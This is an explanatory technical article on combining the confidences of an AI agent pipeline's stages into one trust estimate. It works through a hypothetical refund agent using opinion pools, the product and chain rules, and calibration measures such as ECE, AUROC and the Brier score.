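# How Agentic Pipelines Should Combine Per-Stage Confidences into One Trust Estimate

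## What does a stage's confidence mean, and what should the combined number predict?

In an AI agent, a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, carries out a task by taking actions such as looking up records and calling other software, and it reads each result before taking the next step. Developers often build agents as pipelines, with stages such as retrieving a record, choosing a tool or making a payment. One complete execution of the pipeline is a run, which research papers often call a trajectory. At each stage the system can report a confidence, a number from 0 to 1. The agent's operator usually wants a single number for the whole run, a trust estimate, to decide whether the agent may finish the job alone or a person should check first.

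A hypothetical agent handles refunds for an online shop. It reads the customer's request with confidence 0.98, finds the order in the database with 0.95, chooses the amount with 0.90 and pays with 0.60. It reports the last number before sending the money, while the transfer can still be stopped. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, Anthropic's guide to testing agents, includes a similar example in which the agent must verify the customer's identity, process a refund within a set limit and send a confirmation.

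Common rules for combining the four numbers give the shop a trust estimate for this run of anywhere from 0.43 to above 0.99. If the shop believed the lowest figure, it would expect more than half of such refunds to go wrong, while if it believed the highest, it would hardly ever check them. The results differ because the rules rest on different assumptions about what the four numbers are probabilities of and whether the stages tend to fail together.

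### Where the numbers come from

The easiest method is to ask the model for its confidence. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) had an agent output a whole number from 0 to 100 after every action. This works with any model, though agents' stated confidences tend to be too high.

A stage's confidence can also come from token probabilities. A language model assigns a probability to each token, or small unit of text, that it writes, and a developer can average these probabilities over the text of an action. Many commercial models don't expose them, so in *Confidence Reasoning Graphs*, King, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues (2026) ran a second, open model over the agent's final action and used that model's token probabilities.

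A developer can also run a stage several times and use the share of attempts that agree as its confidence. Agreement is harder to define for actions than for answers. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* that different database queries may return the same result, and that repeating a call may return a different result once the environment has changed.

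Finally, a separate checker can read the record of the run and give its own probability. King and colleagues propose a checker that splits the claim "the agent accomplished its task" into smaller claims and scores each against evidence from the record. This costs 4 to 7 cents per run.

None of these methods settles which event the number is the probability of. A token probability is, strictly, the chance that a model would write those words, and a vote share estimates the chance that the agent would do the same thing again. Either may correlate with success without being the probability of success. Even the meaning of a stated confidence depends on the prompt's wording, and "how confident are you?" doesn't specify an event.

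### Local success and run success

The 0.60 at the payment stage could mean a 60% chance of local success, where the stage does its own job correctly. Here, that means the sum handed over by the previous stage reaches the right account. Or it could mean a 60% chance of run success, where the whole refund ends well, given everything the agent has read and done so far. Hathidara writes local success as P(current step correct) and run success as P(Y = 1 | h), where Y is 1 if the agent solves the task and h is the history so far (the prompt, the earlier actions and the environment's responses to them).

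A step can succeed in a run that fails, and the reverse also happens. The agent may transfer 80 dollars without error when the shop owed the customer 50. Or it may open the wrong order, notice that the name does not match, and search again, so that the run succeeds despite a failed step. *AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Ye and colleagues, 2026) reports human labels for 8,509 individual steps in 1,000 agent runs, where a stage may contain several steps. In the runs from τ²-Bench, which simulates customer-service tasks fairly similar to the refund agent's, 8.0% of the steps in successful runs were incorrect and 47.3% of the steps in failed runs were correct. The number of correct steps is therefore a poor guide to whether the customer got the right amount, and a rule that treats one bad step as a failed run will sometimes reject a run that recovered.

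How to combine the confidences depends on what they mean. Four local confidences concern four different events, so the trust estimate has to reflect the chance that all four happen. Four run-level confidences are forecasts of the same event made at different times, like daily forecasts of Saturday's weather. On that reading, 0.98 was the forecast when the agent had seen only the request, and 0.60 is the forecast now that it has also seen the order and the amount. If the last forecast makes good use of the whole history, it already reflects the information behind the earlier ones, and the trust estimate is simply 0.60. Multiplying the four would count the same doubt several times. The earlier forecasts are still useful only where the last one is noisy or where different stages had access to different information.

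The diagnosis also depends on what the numbers mean. If they are local, payment is the least reliable stage. If they are run-level, something discovered just before payment lowered confidence in the whole refund, and the error may be in the order lookup.

### Why local success is hard to label

To test whether a stage succeeds nine times in ten when its local confidence is 0.90, someone has to decide in each case whether the stage did its job. This is usually possible for a line of algebra but often not for an agent's step, because many paths lead to the goal. *AgentPRM* (Xi, Liao and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a web agent that clicks the wrong button and immediately returns with the back button, which leaves it unclear whether the click was an error. It also describes an agent that must leave a page to log in before it can post a comment there, so a step away from the target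 is necessary. Hathidara concludes that local correctness is "ill-defined" in long tasks, since several actions may be right at any given step, and uses only the eventual outcome as a label.

Annotators can still write rules for the doubtful cases, but the rules differ. Fan and colleagues added a neutral label for exploratory steps, and marked every step that depends on an earlier mistake as wrong until the agent corrects the mistake. Under that rule, the payment stage is marked wrong whenever the amount stage is, even if it transferred exactly the sum it received. In *LongRCA Bench*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) asked annotators for the earliest decisive error that the agent never repaired, and excluded later steps that merely carry that error forward. Their rule would fault the amount stage but not the payment stage.

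How well people agree also depends on the task. In the study by Fan and colleagues, two annotators who could see official solutions and the labels of three language models gave the same label to 89.1% of steps. In *LongRCA Bench*, whose failed runs average 156 steps, pairs of annotators picked the same decisive step only 40.3% of the time, and in 38.1% of pairs their choices were more than 20 steps apart. The two figures are compatible because labelling every step is a different task from finding the decisive one. But the low agreement in *LongRCA Bench* makes local confidences hard to score in long runs, because scoring a stage's confidence requires people to agree on whether the event it predicts happened. The refund agent is easier to score because each of its four stages has a definite output, and the shop can look up whether the order was the right one.

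Researchers often avoid human labels by restarting the agent or model from an intermediate point and counting how many continuations succeed. If K of N continuations reach the right answer, K/N estimates the partial run's probability of success (*Process Rewards with Learned Reliability*, 2026), so six successes in eight attempts give 0.75. But this estimate applies to the run rather than to any single step. *SCAN* (2025) notes that such labels measure the potential of the model that continues the run, which can recover from a bad step or make a mistake after a good one.

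*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) compares checkers trained on labels generated automatically from sampled continuations with checkers trained on human judgements of each step. At finding the first wrong step in a solution, the checker trained on 264,000 human-labelled samples reached an average F1 of 56.5, a score out of 100 that balances performance on flawed and sound solutions. The checker trained on 860,000 automatically labelled samples reached 40.1. At picking the best of eight finished solutions, however, the automatically labelled checker did slightly better, with 65.9% correct against 64.9%. These tests used mathematics problems rather than agent runs, but they suggest that a score trained on one event should not be read as the probability of another.

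### The target is run success

The trust estimate should be the probability that the whole run succeeds, whatever the stage confidences mean. The shop loses money when the wrong refund goes out, even if the three earlier stages were done well. Run success is also easier to record, since each run has a single yes-or-no outcome.

Success needs a definition, and the agent's own report isn't an adequate one. Anthropic distinguishes the transcript of a run from its outcome. An agent may say at the end that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. For the refund agent, the outcome is whether the right sum is in the right account. Written definitions of success can also be wrong. Claude Opus 4.5 failed one flight-booking test as written because it found a loophole in the airline's policy, which gave the customer a better result than the expected solution.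 A trust estimate that correctly predicted the test result would have been wrong about whether the agent served the customer well.

A run-level target also leaves open how much of the run the estimate should use. *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (2026) defines confidence as the probability of success given the entire run, including every output and observation. According to *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026), existing methods typically judged confidence from the final action alone. In the refund example, using only the final action gives 0.60 whether the order lookup had a confidence of 0.95 or 0.20. This is harmless only if the final number already accounts for the lookup.

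### How to tell whether an estimate is any good

A trust estimate is calibrated if, among the runs that receive probability p, a fraction p succeed. The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, the analyst sorts runs into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and actual success rate in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of runs. A perfect score is zero. The score depends on the number of bins and where their edges fall, and Lin and colleagues note that such choices can change which method scores best.

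Calibration does not measure discrimination, the ability to rank successful runs above failed ones. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures discrimination as the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher score than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting half. Random ranking gets 0.5 and perfect ranking gets 1. The Brier score reflects both calibration and discrimination. It is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure), so lower is better.

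Suppose the shop has records of 100 refund runs, of which 85 succeeded. One score gives every run 0.85. A second gives 0.95 to 80 runs, of which 76 succeeded, and 0.45 to the remaining 20, of which 9 succeeded. A third gives each run half of its second score.

| Score | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 for every run | 0 | 0.128 | 0.50 |
| 0.95 for 80 runs, 0.45 for 20 | 0 | 0.088 | 0.81 |
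| 0.475 for 80 runs, 0.225 for 20 | 0.425 | 0.278 | 0.81 |

The constant score is perfectly calibrated, but the shop can't use it to decide which refunds to check. The halved score has a poor ECE but ranks runs exactly as well as the original score, and the shop could repair it by doubling it. Using past outcomes to correct a badly scaled score in this way is called recalibration. It can't make a constant score rank runs, because every run would still get the same score.

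Real agent runs have produced scores close to the constant score. On SWE-Bench Verified, a set of tasks in which agents fix bugs in real software, King and colleagues found that the token probabilities from their second model had a fairly low ECE of 0.10 but an AUROC of 0.47, slightly worse than chance. The scores clustered near the average, with a mean of 0.69 where 73% of runs succeeded. Asking a model for its confidence in each run gave a worse ECE, 0.18, but a better AUROC, 0.66. Their own checker, with the same model, had the lowest ECE, 0.09, but its AUROC was only 0.57. Someone who reports only one of these measures can therefore choose which method looks best.

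AUROC can also mislead, because it depends on which cases the analyst compares. *From Passive Metric to Active Signal*, a survey by Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), describes confidence scores that match average accuracy well across many questions but struggle to separate right from wrong answers to a single question. A high AUROC over a mixed set of tasks may reflect only that some tasks are easier. A step's position in the run can have a similar effect. When Hathidara pooled the steps of many runs in three test environments, a predictor that used only the step's position and the length of the output reached AUROCs of 0.79 to 0.86. In two of the environments, it did at least as well as Hathidara's trained confidence. A shop comparing trust estimates should score every run at the same moment, just before payment, and compare the estimates within groups of similarly difficult refunds.

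## How do the linear and logarithmic pools combine confidences?

Statisticians devised opinion pools for panels of experts who disagree about a single event. In *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, Dietrich and List (2014) describe three climate experts who put the chance of one degree of warming within 20 years at 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, and who must report one figure to the government. Pooling the refund agent's four confidences (0.98, 0.95, 0.90 and 0.60) also makes sense if they are run-level, but mostly doesn't if they are local.

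### The two formulas

The linear pool is the weighted arithmetic mean of the confidences. If the confidences are p₁ to pₙ, and the weights w₁ to wₙ are non-negative and sum to 1, then

linear pool = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

With a weight of one quarter on each stage, the linear pool gives the refund run a confidence of (0.98 + 0.95 + 0.90 + 0.60) / 4 = 0.858. That would be the right confidence for someone who thinks exactly one of the four forecasts deserves trust but has no idea which. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (Lee, Kondor and Ngo, 2026) similarly compares the linear pool to picking one member of a group at random and adopting that member's opinion.

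The logarithmic pool averages odds instead. The odds of success are the probability of success divided by the probability of failure, so 0.90 becomes 0.90/0.10 = 9. To pool the odds, raise each to the power of its weight and multiply the results, which gives their weighted geometric mean. Pooled odds of O then correspond to a probability of O/(1 + O). In logarithms the same rule is a weighted arithmetic mean, where P is the pooled probability:

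ln(P / (1 − P)) = w₁ ln(p₁ / (1 − p₁)) + … + wₙ ln(pₙ / (1 − pₙ))

| Stage | Confidence | Odds | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the request | 0.98 | 49 | 3.89 |
| Find the order | 0.95 | 19 | 2.94 |
| Choose the amount | 0.90 | 9 | 2.20 |
| Pay | 0.60 | 1.5 | 0.41 |

The four log-odds average 2.36, which corresponds to odds of 10.6 and a probability of 0.914. The same calculation works with unequal weights. If the shop gave the payment forecast a weight of 0.7 because it came last, and each of the others 0.1, the linear pool would fall to 0.703 and the logarithmic pool to 0.766.

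The logarithmic pool averages log-odds, which measure the strength of evidence, as Neyman (2024) explains in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*. Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, new evidence adds an amount to the log-odds of an event, positive if the evidence favours the event and negative if it counts against it. If all the forecasters started from the same probability, the logarithmic pool gives the forecast of someone who also started there and whose evidence is as strong as the average of theirs.

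The two pools differ most when one forecast is extreme. Neyman and Roughgarden (2022), in *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses*, combine a forecast of 0.001 with one of 0.5. The linear pool gives about 0.25 and the logarithmic pool about 0.03. They prefer 0.03 because a calibrated forecaster needs very strong evidence to go as low as 0.001, whereas a forecast of 0.5 may rest on no evidence.

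They also connect the choice of pool to how the operator scores forecasts. Under log loss, the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to the actual outcome. The logarithmic pool then guarantees the largest improvement, whatever the outcome, over trusting one forecaster at random. Under the Brier score, the linear pool provides this guarantee, so an operator who judges trust estimates by Brier score has at least one reason to prefer it.

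### Two different geometric means

The plain geometric mean of the four probabilities is (0.98 × 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.60)^(1/4) = 0.842, well below the logarithmic pool's 0.914. A developer who reads that the pool is a geometric mean may compute the lower figure by mistake.

The missing step is to rescale. The four chances of failure are 0.02, 0.05, 0.10 and 0.40, and their geometric mean is 0.080. Adding this to the geometric mean for success, 0.842, gives 0.922 instead of 1. Dividing 0.842 by 0.922 gives the logarithmic pool, 0.914. Pettigrew and Weisberg note in *Geometric Pooling* that the geometric means of probabilities don't always sum to 1 across the possible outcomes. Anyone using them has to first fix a list of mutually exclusive outcomes and then rescale across that list.

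Without rescaling, the geometric mean gives different results depending on whether the shop averages the chances of success or the chances of failure. The geometric mean of the chances of success is 0.842, but that of the chances of failure is 0.080, which implies a 0.920 chance of success. Neither the linear nor the logarithmic pool has this inconsistency. Rescaling also matters in practice, since the unscaled 0.842 predicts about 16 bad refunds in 100 and the rescaled 0.914 predicts about 9.

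The geometric mean of probabilities can never exceed their arithmetic mean, which is the linear pool. The logarithmic pool is also a geometric mean, but it is higher than the linear pool in most runs, so it is usually the less cautious choice.

### Why the logarithmic pool is usually more permissive

With equal weights and every confidence above 0.5, the logarithmic pool is never below the linear pool. To prove this, write L(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)) for the log-odds. The first derivative of L is 1 / (p(1 − p)), which is always positive, so L rises with p. The second derivative is (2p − 1) / (p²(1 − p)²), which is positive whenever p is above one half. On that range L is therefore convex, meaning that its graph bends upwards. Jensen's inequality states that the average of a convex function's values is at least the function's value at the average:

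average of L(pᵢ) ≥ L(average of pᵢ)

The left side is the log-odds of the logarithmic pool and the right side is the log-odds of the linear pool. Since L is increasing, the logarithmic pool is at least as large as the linear pool, and the two are equal only if all the confidences are equal. The proof also works for unequal positive weights that sum to 1, as long as both pools use the same weights.

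Agents' confidences tend to be high, so this is the usual case. Suppose the shop lets the agent issue a refund without human review whenever the trust estimate is at least 0.90. The agent would issue the example refund without review under the logarithmic pool, which gives an estimate of 0.914, but a person would have to review it under the linear pool, which gives 0.858.

Below one half L bends the other way. If every confidence is under 0.5, the logarithmic pool is the lower of the two, and if some are above and some below, either can be lower. A single doubtful stage rarely changes the order, though. With the first three confidences left as they are, the payment confidence would have to fall to about 0.004 before the logarithmic pool dropped below the linear one. (At exactly zero it collapses to zero.)

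The logarithmic pool is also very sensitive to differences near the top of the scale. Raising the confidence for reading the request from 0.98 to 0.99 increases the pool as much as raising the payment confidence from 0.60 to 0.75. In the linear pool, the payment change has fifteen times the effect of the other. If the agent had reported 0.999 for reading the request, the logarithmic pool would be 0.957, while the linear pool would rise only slightly, to 0.862. The shop would need records of hundreds of runs to check whether 0.999 was more accurate than 0.98. This weakens Neyman and Roughgarden's argument for taking extreme forecasts at face value, which assumes that forecasters are calibrated, but agents are often overconfident.

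### The case for the linear pool

The linear pool is attractive in theory mainly because it respects marginalisation. Suppose the shop distinguishes two ways a refund can fail, and two checkers, A and B, give a probability to each outcome.

| | Right refund | Wrong amount | Wrong account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checker A | 0.80 | 0.19 | 0.01 |
| Checker B | 0.80 | 0.01 | 0.19 |
| Linear pool | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
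| Logarithmic pool | 0.902 | 0.049 | 0.049 |

If the shop merges the two failures into one outcome before pooling, both checkers report 0.80 for success and both pools return 0.80. If it pools all three outcomes and then merges the failures, the linear pool still returns 0.80, but the logarithmic pool returns 0.902. *Graphical Representations of Consensus Belief* (Pennock and Wellman, 2013) says that a pool respects marginalisation if the order of these steps makes no difference.

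Under the logarithmic pool, dividing failure into finer categories can raise the pooled chance of success but never lower it (this follows from Hölder's inequality). A developer could therefore raise the trust estimate by adding error categories to a form. Dietrich and List cite resistance to this kind of manipulation as one practical argument for linear pooling.

They also report a theorem, which others proved in the early 1980s, that only linear pools have both of these features when there are more than two possible outcomes: the pooled probability of an event depends only on the probabilities the members gave that event, and the pool keeps the members' opinions when they are all the same. The first feature is equivalent to marginalisation.

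The restriction to more than two outcomes matters for agents whose stages each report a single number for success. With no separate failures to merge, the logarithmic pool passes the test trivially, so the shop can't use marginalisation to choose between the pools.

Even with several outcomes, the logarithmic pool may give the better answer. Neyman imagines a monster hiding under one of three beds. One expert looks under the first bed and another under the second, and neither sees it. The linear pool gives a chance of just below 50% that the monster is under the third bed, and the logarithmic pool gives about 95%. The checkers in the table are in a similar position, since A has nearly ruled out the wrong account and B has nearly ruled out the wrong amount. If both are right, a failed refund is less likely than either thought.

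Linear pooling can also create a dependence that no member believes in. Pennock and Wellman give an example in which two agents agree that two events are independent. One agent gives both events a probability of 0.5, and the other gives them 0.8 and 0.6. The linear pool gives the events probabilities of 0.65 and 0.55, whose product is 0.358, but it gives a probability of 0.365 to both happening. In this example, the logarithmic pool keeps the events independent. Dietrich and List doubt that a pool must always preserve independence, especially when the agreement is accidental.

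They conclude overall that the linear pool can be justified as a fair procedure, in which everyone's opinion counts, but not as a way of tracking the truth. Fairness may matter on a committee, but a shop has no obligation to treat the stages of its software fairly.

### The case for the logarithmic pool

The main theoretical argument for the logarithmic pool is that it is externally Bayesian, meaning that a panel reaches the same probability whether it combines its opinions before or after learning the result of an experiment. *Characterization of Externally Bayesian Pooling Operators* (Genest, McConway and Schervish, 1986) analyzes this property.

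Suppose two of the refund agent's forecasts are 0.98 and 0.60, and the shop's fraud filter then raises a warning. Such warnings are ten times as likely in failing runs as in successful ones, so Bayes' rule divides the odds of success by ten.

| | Pool, then update | Update, then pool |
|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 0.27 | 0.48 |
| Logarithmic pool | 0.46 | 0.46 |

If a warning divides the odds by ten, the linear pool's trust estimate depends on whether the software applies the warning before or after averaging. The logarithmic pool gives the same estimate either way, because dividing all the odds by ten also divides their geometric mean by ten.

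The forecast of 0.60 implied a much higher chance of a warning than the forecast of 0.98 did, so the warning is evidence that 0.60 was the better forecast. The linear pool is inconsistent because updating the pooled number takes this evidence into account, while updating each forecast separately and averaging with the old weights does not. An operator could fix this by shifting weight towards the forecasts that best predicted each new piece of evidence, but the logarithmic pool needs no such bookkeeping.

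*A Characterization Theorem for Externally Bayesian Groups* (Genest, 1984) proves that, under certain regularity conditions, the logarithmic pool with non-negative weights summing to 1 is the only externally Bayesian formula. The theorem assumes that all members agree on how strongly the new data bear on each hypothesis. For a single yes-or-no event, however, external Bayesianity alone doesn't single out the logarithmic pool. Taking the lowest of the members' odds is also externally Bayesian, since the lowest odds are still the lowest after all members divide their odds by ten.

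Pennock and Wellman cite another proof by Genest that no pool can satisfy both marginalisation and external Bayesianity while also preserving unanimous opinions and avoiding dictatorship, where the pool always copies one member. Dictatorship is clearly unacceptable for a committee, but it may be exactly right for an agent, because a weight of 1 on the last forecast and zero on the others satisfies both marginalisation and external Bayesianity. The theorem constrains an agent only when the earlier forecasts still add information to the last one.

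### What the sum of the weights means

Suppose three checkers each report a 0.8 chance that a refund will end well, which is odds of 4 to 1. If each weight is one third, the logarithmic pool is 0.8. If each weight is 1, so that they sum to 3, the pooled odds are 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 to 1, which is a probability of 64/65, or about 0.985.

Either answer can be correct. If the checkers all read the same record and noticed the same things, the second and third reports add nothing, and 0.8 is right. If each has separate evidence, the reports reinforce one another. Neyman shows that weights of 1 are exactly right when the pieces of evidence are independent given the outcome, meaning that one checker's evidence doesn't help predict another's among successful runs or among failed runs. According to Roche (2019), in *Composite Bayesian inference*, weights that sum to 1 implicitly assume maximum redundancy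 and tend to produce cautious probabilities, while weights of 1 each assume independence and may produce overconfident ones. Roche recommends learning the weights from past outcomes where these are available.

Dietrich and List make the same distinction between shared and private information. They favour geometric pooling for shared information and what they call multiplicative pooling for private information. Multiplicative pooling multiplies the probabilities for each outcome and then rescales the results. For a yes-or-no event with an even prior, it is the same as the logarithmic pool with every weight set to 1. It is easy to confuse with the product rule, which doesn't rescale and estimates the chance that several different events all happen.

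Separate evidence is not always independent in the required sense. Neyman describes a coin whose chance of heads is unknown, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. Two experts forecast tomorrow's toss, and each has seen one earlier toss land heads, so both say 2/3. The right combined forecast is 2/3 if they saw the same toss and 3/4 if they saw different ones. In the second case, giving each expert a weight of 1 would produce odds of 2 × 2 = 4, a probability of 0.80, which is too high. The two tosses are partly redundant as evidence about tomorrow because they are informative only through what they reveal about the same coin. The weights should therefore sum to about 1.58, between 1 for identical evidence and 2 for fully independent evidence.

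Pettigrew and Weisberg find a similar loss of information when people pool their beliefs about a coin's bias. Suppose two people start with the same beliefs, then one sees 70 heads in 100 tosses and the other sees 30 heads in a different 100. Pooling with equal weights that sum to 1 gives them the beliefs of someone who saw 50 heads in 100 tosses, although together they saw 100 heads in 200. Their pooled estimate of the bias is about right, but they hold it less firmly than they should.

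When the weights don't sum to 1, the starting probability, or prior, also matters. The figure of 0.985 assumes an even prior, a 50% chance of success before anyone looks at the run. The general rule adds up changes from the prior:

log-odds of the pool = log-odds of the prior + the weighted sum of (log-odds of each report − log-odds of the prior)

Suppose instead that 85% of the shop's refunds normally succeed. A report of 0.8 is now weak evidence against success, and three independent reports of 0.8 lower the estimate to 0.67. The same three reports, each with a weight of 1, can therefore give 0.985 or 0.67 depending on the prior. If the weights sum to 1, the prior cancels out and the estimate is 0.8 in both cases.

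Raising the sum of the weights above 1 moves the estimate away from the prior, which forecasting researchers call extremising. The pool also stops being externally Bayesian. If three checkers each take account of the same fraud warning and the shop then adds their log-odds with weights of 1, the warning counts three times. The linear pool allows even less adjustment of this kind, because the result can exceed 1. Three reports of 0.8, each counted as a change from an even prior with a weight of 1, give 0.5 + 0.3 + 0.3 + 0.3 = 1.4.

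For the refund agent, giving each of the four forecasts a weight of 1 and using an even prior produces 0.9999. That would be reasonable only if the forecasts rested on independent evidence about the refund, but they share one history. Weights that sum to about 1 are therefore a much safer default for stages of the same run, though a checker with access to separate records might justify a higher sum.

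### Averaging local successes

If the four confidences are local, the linear pool with equal weights equals the expected share of stages that succeed. The four probabilities add up to the expected number of successes, 3.43, and dividing by four gives the share, 0.858. This holds whether or not the stages tend to fail together, because expected values always add.

However, the expected share of successful stages can differ from the chance that the run succeeds. Suppose a run needs two stages, each of which works half the time. If the stages always work or fail together, half the runs succeed. If exactly one of them works in every run, no run succeeds, even though the average confidence is still 0.5.

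The average also ignores the length of the run. Twenty stages with a local confidence of 0.95 have the same average as two, though the expected number of failed stages is 1 in the longer run and 0.1 in the shorter one. This follows from unanimity, which Pennock and Wellman call one of two "seemingly incontrovertible" assumptions in pooling theory. A pooled value of 0.95 is sensible when twenty forecasters all give that chance for the same event, but it is far too high when twenty different things must all go right and each has a 0.95 chance, unless they nearly always fail together.

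The logarithmic pool's value of 0.914 lacks even the linear pool's modest interpretation here, because it averages the strength of evidence about four different events and isn't the probability of any single event. External Bayesianity no longer helps either, because it applies only when new evidence changes the odds of every forecast by the same factor. Learning that the customer has two orders with similar names should lower confidence in the order lookup, but it has little bearing on whether the payment system will transfer the sum it receives.

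If the refund succeeds only when all four stages do, its chance of success can't exceed 0.60, the chance that the payment stage succeeds. The linear pool, the logarithmic pool and the geometric mean of the probabilities all give at least 0.84.

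## When is multiplying the confidences correct?

The product rule multiplies the stage confidences together. For the refund run it gives 0.98 × 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.60 = 0.503, which is necessarily below the payment stage's 0.60. With local confidences, the product at least estimates the right quantity. But 0.503 is only correct if the refund needs all four stages and each confidence is conditional on the earlier stages having succeeded (or would be the same without that condition).

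### From the chain rule to the product

The conditional probability of B given A, written P(B | A), is the share of cases with A that also have B. It follows that P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A). Write S₁ to S₄ for the events that the refund agent's four stages succeed. Applying the same step three times gives the chain rule:

P(all four succeed) = P(S₁) × P(S₂ | S₁) × P(S₃ | S₁, S₂) × P(S₄ | S₁, S₂, S₃)

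The chain rule needs no assumption about how the stages affect one another. Suppose the agent reads the request correctly in 980 of 1,000 refund runs. It also finds the right order in 95% of those 980, or 931. It chooses the right amount in 90% of those 931, or about 838, and the money arrives in 60% of those 838, or about 503. Each percentage applies only to runs in which everything has gone right so far. Lin and colleagues compare this to survival analysis, the statistics of lifespans. They treat the chance that a stage fails, given that every earlier stage succeeded, as the equivalent of a death rate.

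Multiplying unconditional chances, which count every run whatever happened earlier, can count the same error more than once. *AgentProcessBench*, for example, labels a step wrong if it depends on an uncorrected mistake. Under that rule, if the agent never corrects itself, the four success rates in the same 1,000 runs are 0.98, 0.931, 0.838 and 0.503. Their product, 0.384, is too low because the last rate is already the chance that the whole refund succeeds, and multiplying it by the other three counts earlier errors again.

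Multiplying the confidences can be correct if the payment stage only has to deliver the sum it received, because its success rate may be the same whether that sum was right or wrong. Its overall success rate then equals its success rate after a correct sum. Independence between all the stages guarantees this kind of equality, but Lin and colleagues show that a weaker condition is enough, namely that each stage's success is uncorrelated with all earlier stages having succeeded. Otherwise, the gap between the product and the true chance that every stage succeeds depends on how strongly the stages' errors are correlated.

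An agent's stated confidence in one stage may include some doubt about earlier stages. At the payment stage, the model has read the history but can't tell from it whether the earlier stages succeeded, because a wrong order can look normal. If the agent says 0.60 partly because it doubts the order, multiplying by 0.95 for the order lookup counts that doubt twice. A developer can reduce the overlap by asking the agent a narrower question, such as how likely the transfer is to reach the customer, assuming that the order and the amount are right.

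King and colleagues describe a version of their checker that would score each claim on the assumption that the previous ones are true. The order of the claims wouldn't matter if the probabilities were exact, but it might with a model's estimates. They chose the simpler method of scoring each claim alone and multiplying the scores, which treats the claims as independent given the record of the run.

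The four confidences should also be based on the same information. Suppose the agent gave the order lookup 0.95 when the search returned a result, then saw that the name and item matched the customer's message. The chance that this is the right order might now be 0.99, which would make the product just before payment 0.524. The logged confidences for earlier stages don't reflect such later evidence, so the shop should have the agent rescore those stages before payment.

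### Long runs

The product falls quickly as runs get longer. Ten stages at 0.95 give 0.599, and fifty give 0.077.

| Confidence at each stage | 4 stages | 10 stages | 50 stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.656 | 0.349 | 0.005 |
| 0.95 | 0.815 | 0.599 | 0.077 |
| 0.99 | 0.961 | 0.904 | 0.605 |
| 0.999 | 0.996 | 0.990 | 0.951 |

If every stage has a 0.95 chance of succeeding given that the earlier stages succeeded, multiplying the confidences is correct, and about 8% of runs will get through fifty stages. But small errors in the stage confidences also compound. If the correct chance is 0.96 at every stage, about 13% of runs will succeed.

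Even rounding matters in a pipeline this long. Both Hathidara's agent and the checker by King and colleagues use only whole percentages. If the correct confidence for each of fifty stages is 0.998, the chance that all succeed is 0.905. An agent limited to whole percentages would get a product of 0.605 if it reported 0.99 for every stage, or 1 if it reported 1.00 for every stage. It would get close to 0.905 only if it happened to mix the two in the right proportion.

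### When the run does not need every stage

The chain rule gives the chance that every stage succeeds. This equals the chance that the run succeeds only if the stages are "individually necessary and jointly sufficient", which is what King and colleagues require of the claims they split success into. For an agent fixing a bug, for example, the claims are that the bug is gone and that the fix broke nothing else.

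The product is too high if every stage can succeed and the task can still fail. For example, none of the refund agent's four stages checks whether the customer has already had a refund. If the customer has already had one in 5% of the cases where all four stages succeed, the true chance of success is 0.478, lower than the product of 0.503.

More often, agents can recover from mistakes, so not every stage has to succeed on the first attempt and the product is too low. For example, if an agent makes a mistake at 5% of its steps but repairs four out of five of those mistakes, only 1% of its steps leave lasting damage. Its chance of success over fifty steps is then 0.605, while the product of its first-attempt success rates is 0.077.

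Multiplying every confidence in the log also causes an error when the agent has abandoned an attempt. Suppose the refund agent searches by email address with a confidence of 0.30, finds nothing, and then searches by order number with the usual 0.95. Multiplying all five confidences gives 0.151, even though the refund doesn't depend on the failed search. When either search would be enough, the software should calculate the chance that at least one works. Before the agent has tried either, that chance is 1 − (0.70 × 0.05) = 0.965, which is higher than both confidences.

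Multiplying the confidences assumes that every stage has to be right the first time, which is sound for mistakes that can't be undone. Lin and colleagues contrast opening the wrong file, which an agent can easily undo, with sending an email to the wrong person. In the refund pipeline, only the payment has to be right the first time. The agent can make as many attempts as it needs at the order and the amount, as long as both are right by the time it pays.

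This suggests multiplying confidences about the state of the work rather than about the steps that led to it. A good refund requires that the order now open is the customer's, but not that the first search worked. Most claims in the checker by King and colleagues are about the state of the work, since they start from the agent's final result and work down.

### Counting a stage as successful while the run can still succeed

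Another solution, which Lin and colleagues consider, is to label a stage successful if the run can still end well after it. Opening the wrong order then counts as a success, because the agent can go back and search again, but paying the wrong person doesn't, unless the shop can recall the money.

With this label, the run succeeds exactly when every stage is labelled 1. Once a good ending becomes impossible, it stays impossible, so all stages after one labelled 0 are also labelled 0, and the last stage's label is the outcome of the run. The chain rule therefore gives the probability that the run succeeds, even for agents that retry and repair.

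For the refund agent, though, the label adds little information. Until it sends the money, the agent could in principle correct any earlier mistake, so the first three stages almost always succeed and their factors are close to 1. The payment factor therefore reflects nearly all the risk and is in effect a forecast of whether the whole run will succeed. The label is more informative in a pipeline with several irreversible actions, such as deleting a record, writing to the customer and then paying.

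Nobody watching a run can directly see whether a good ending is still possible, either. Lin and colleagues point out that estimating this amounts to estimating run success, which is what the shop wanted from the stage confidences. Restarting the agent from an intermediate point can prove that the stage deserved a 1, since one good ending is enough. It can't prove that the stage deserved a 0, because even after eight failures, a ninth attempt might have worked.

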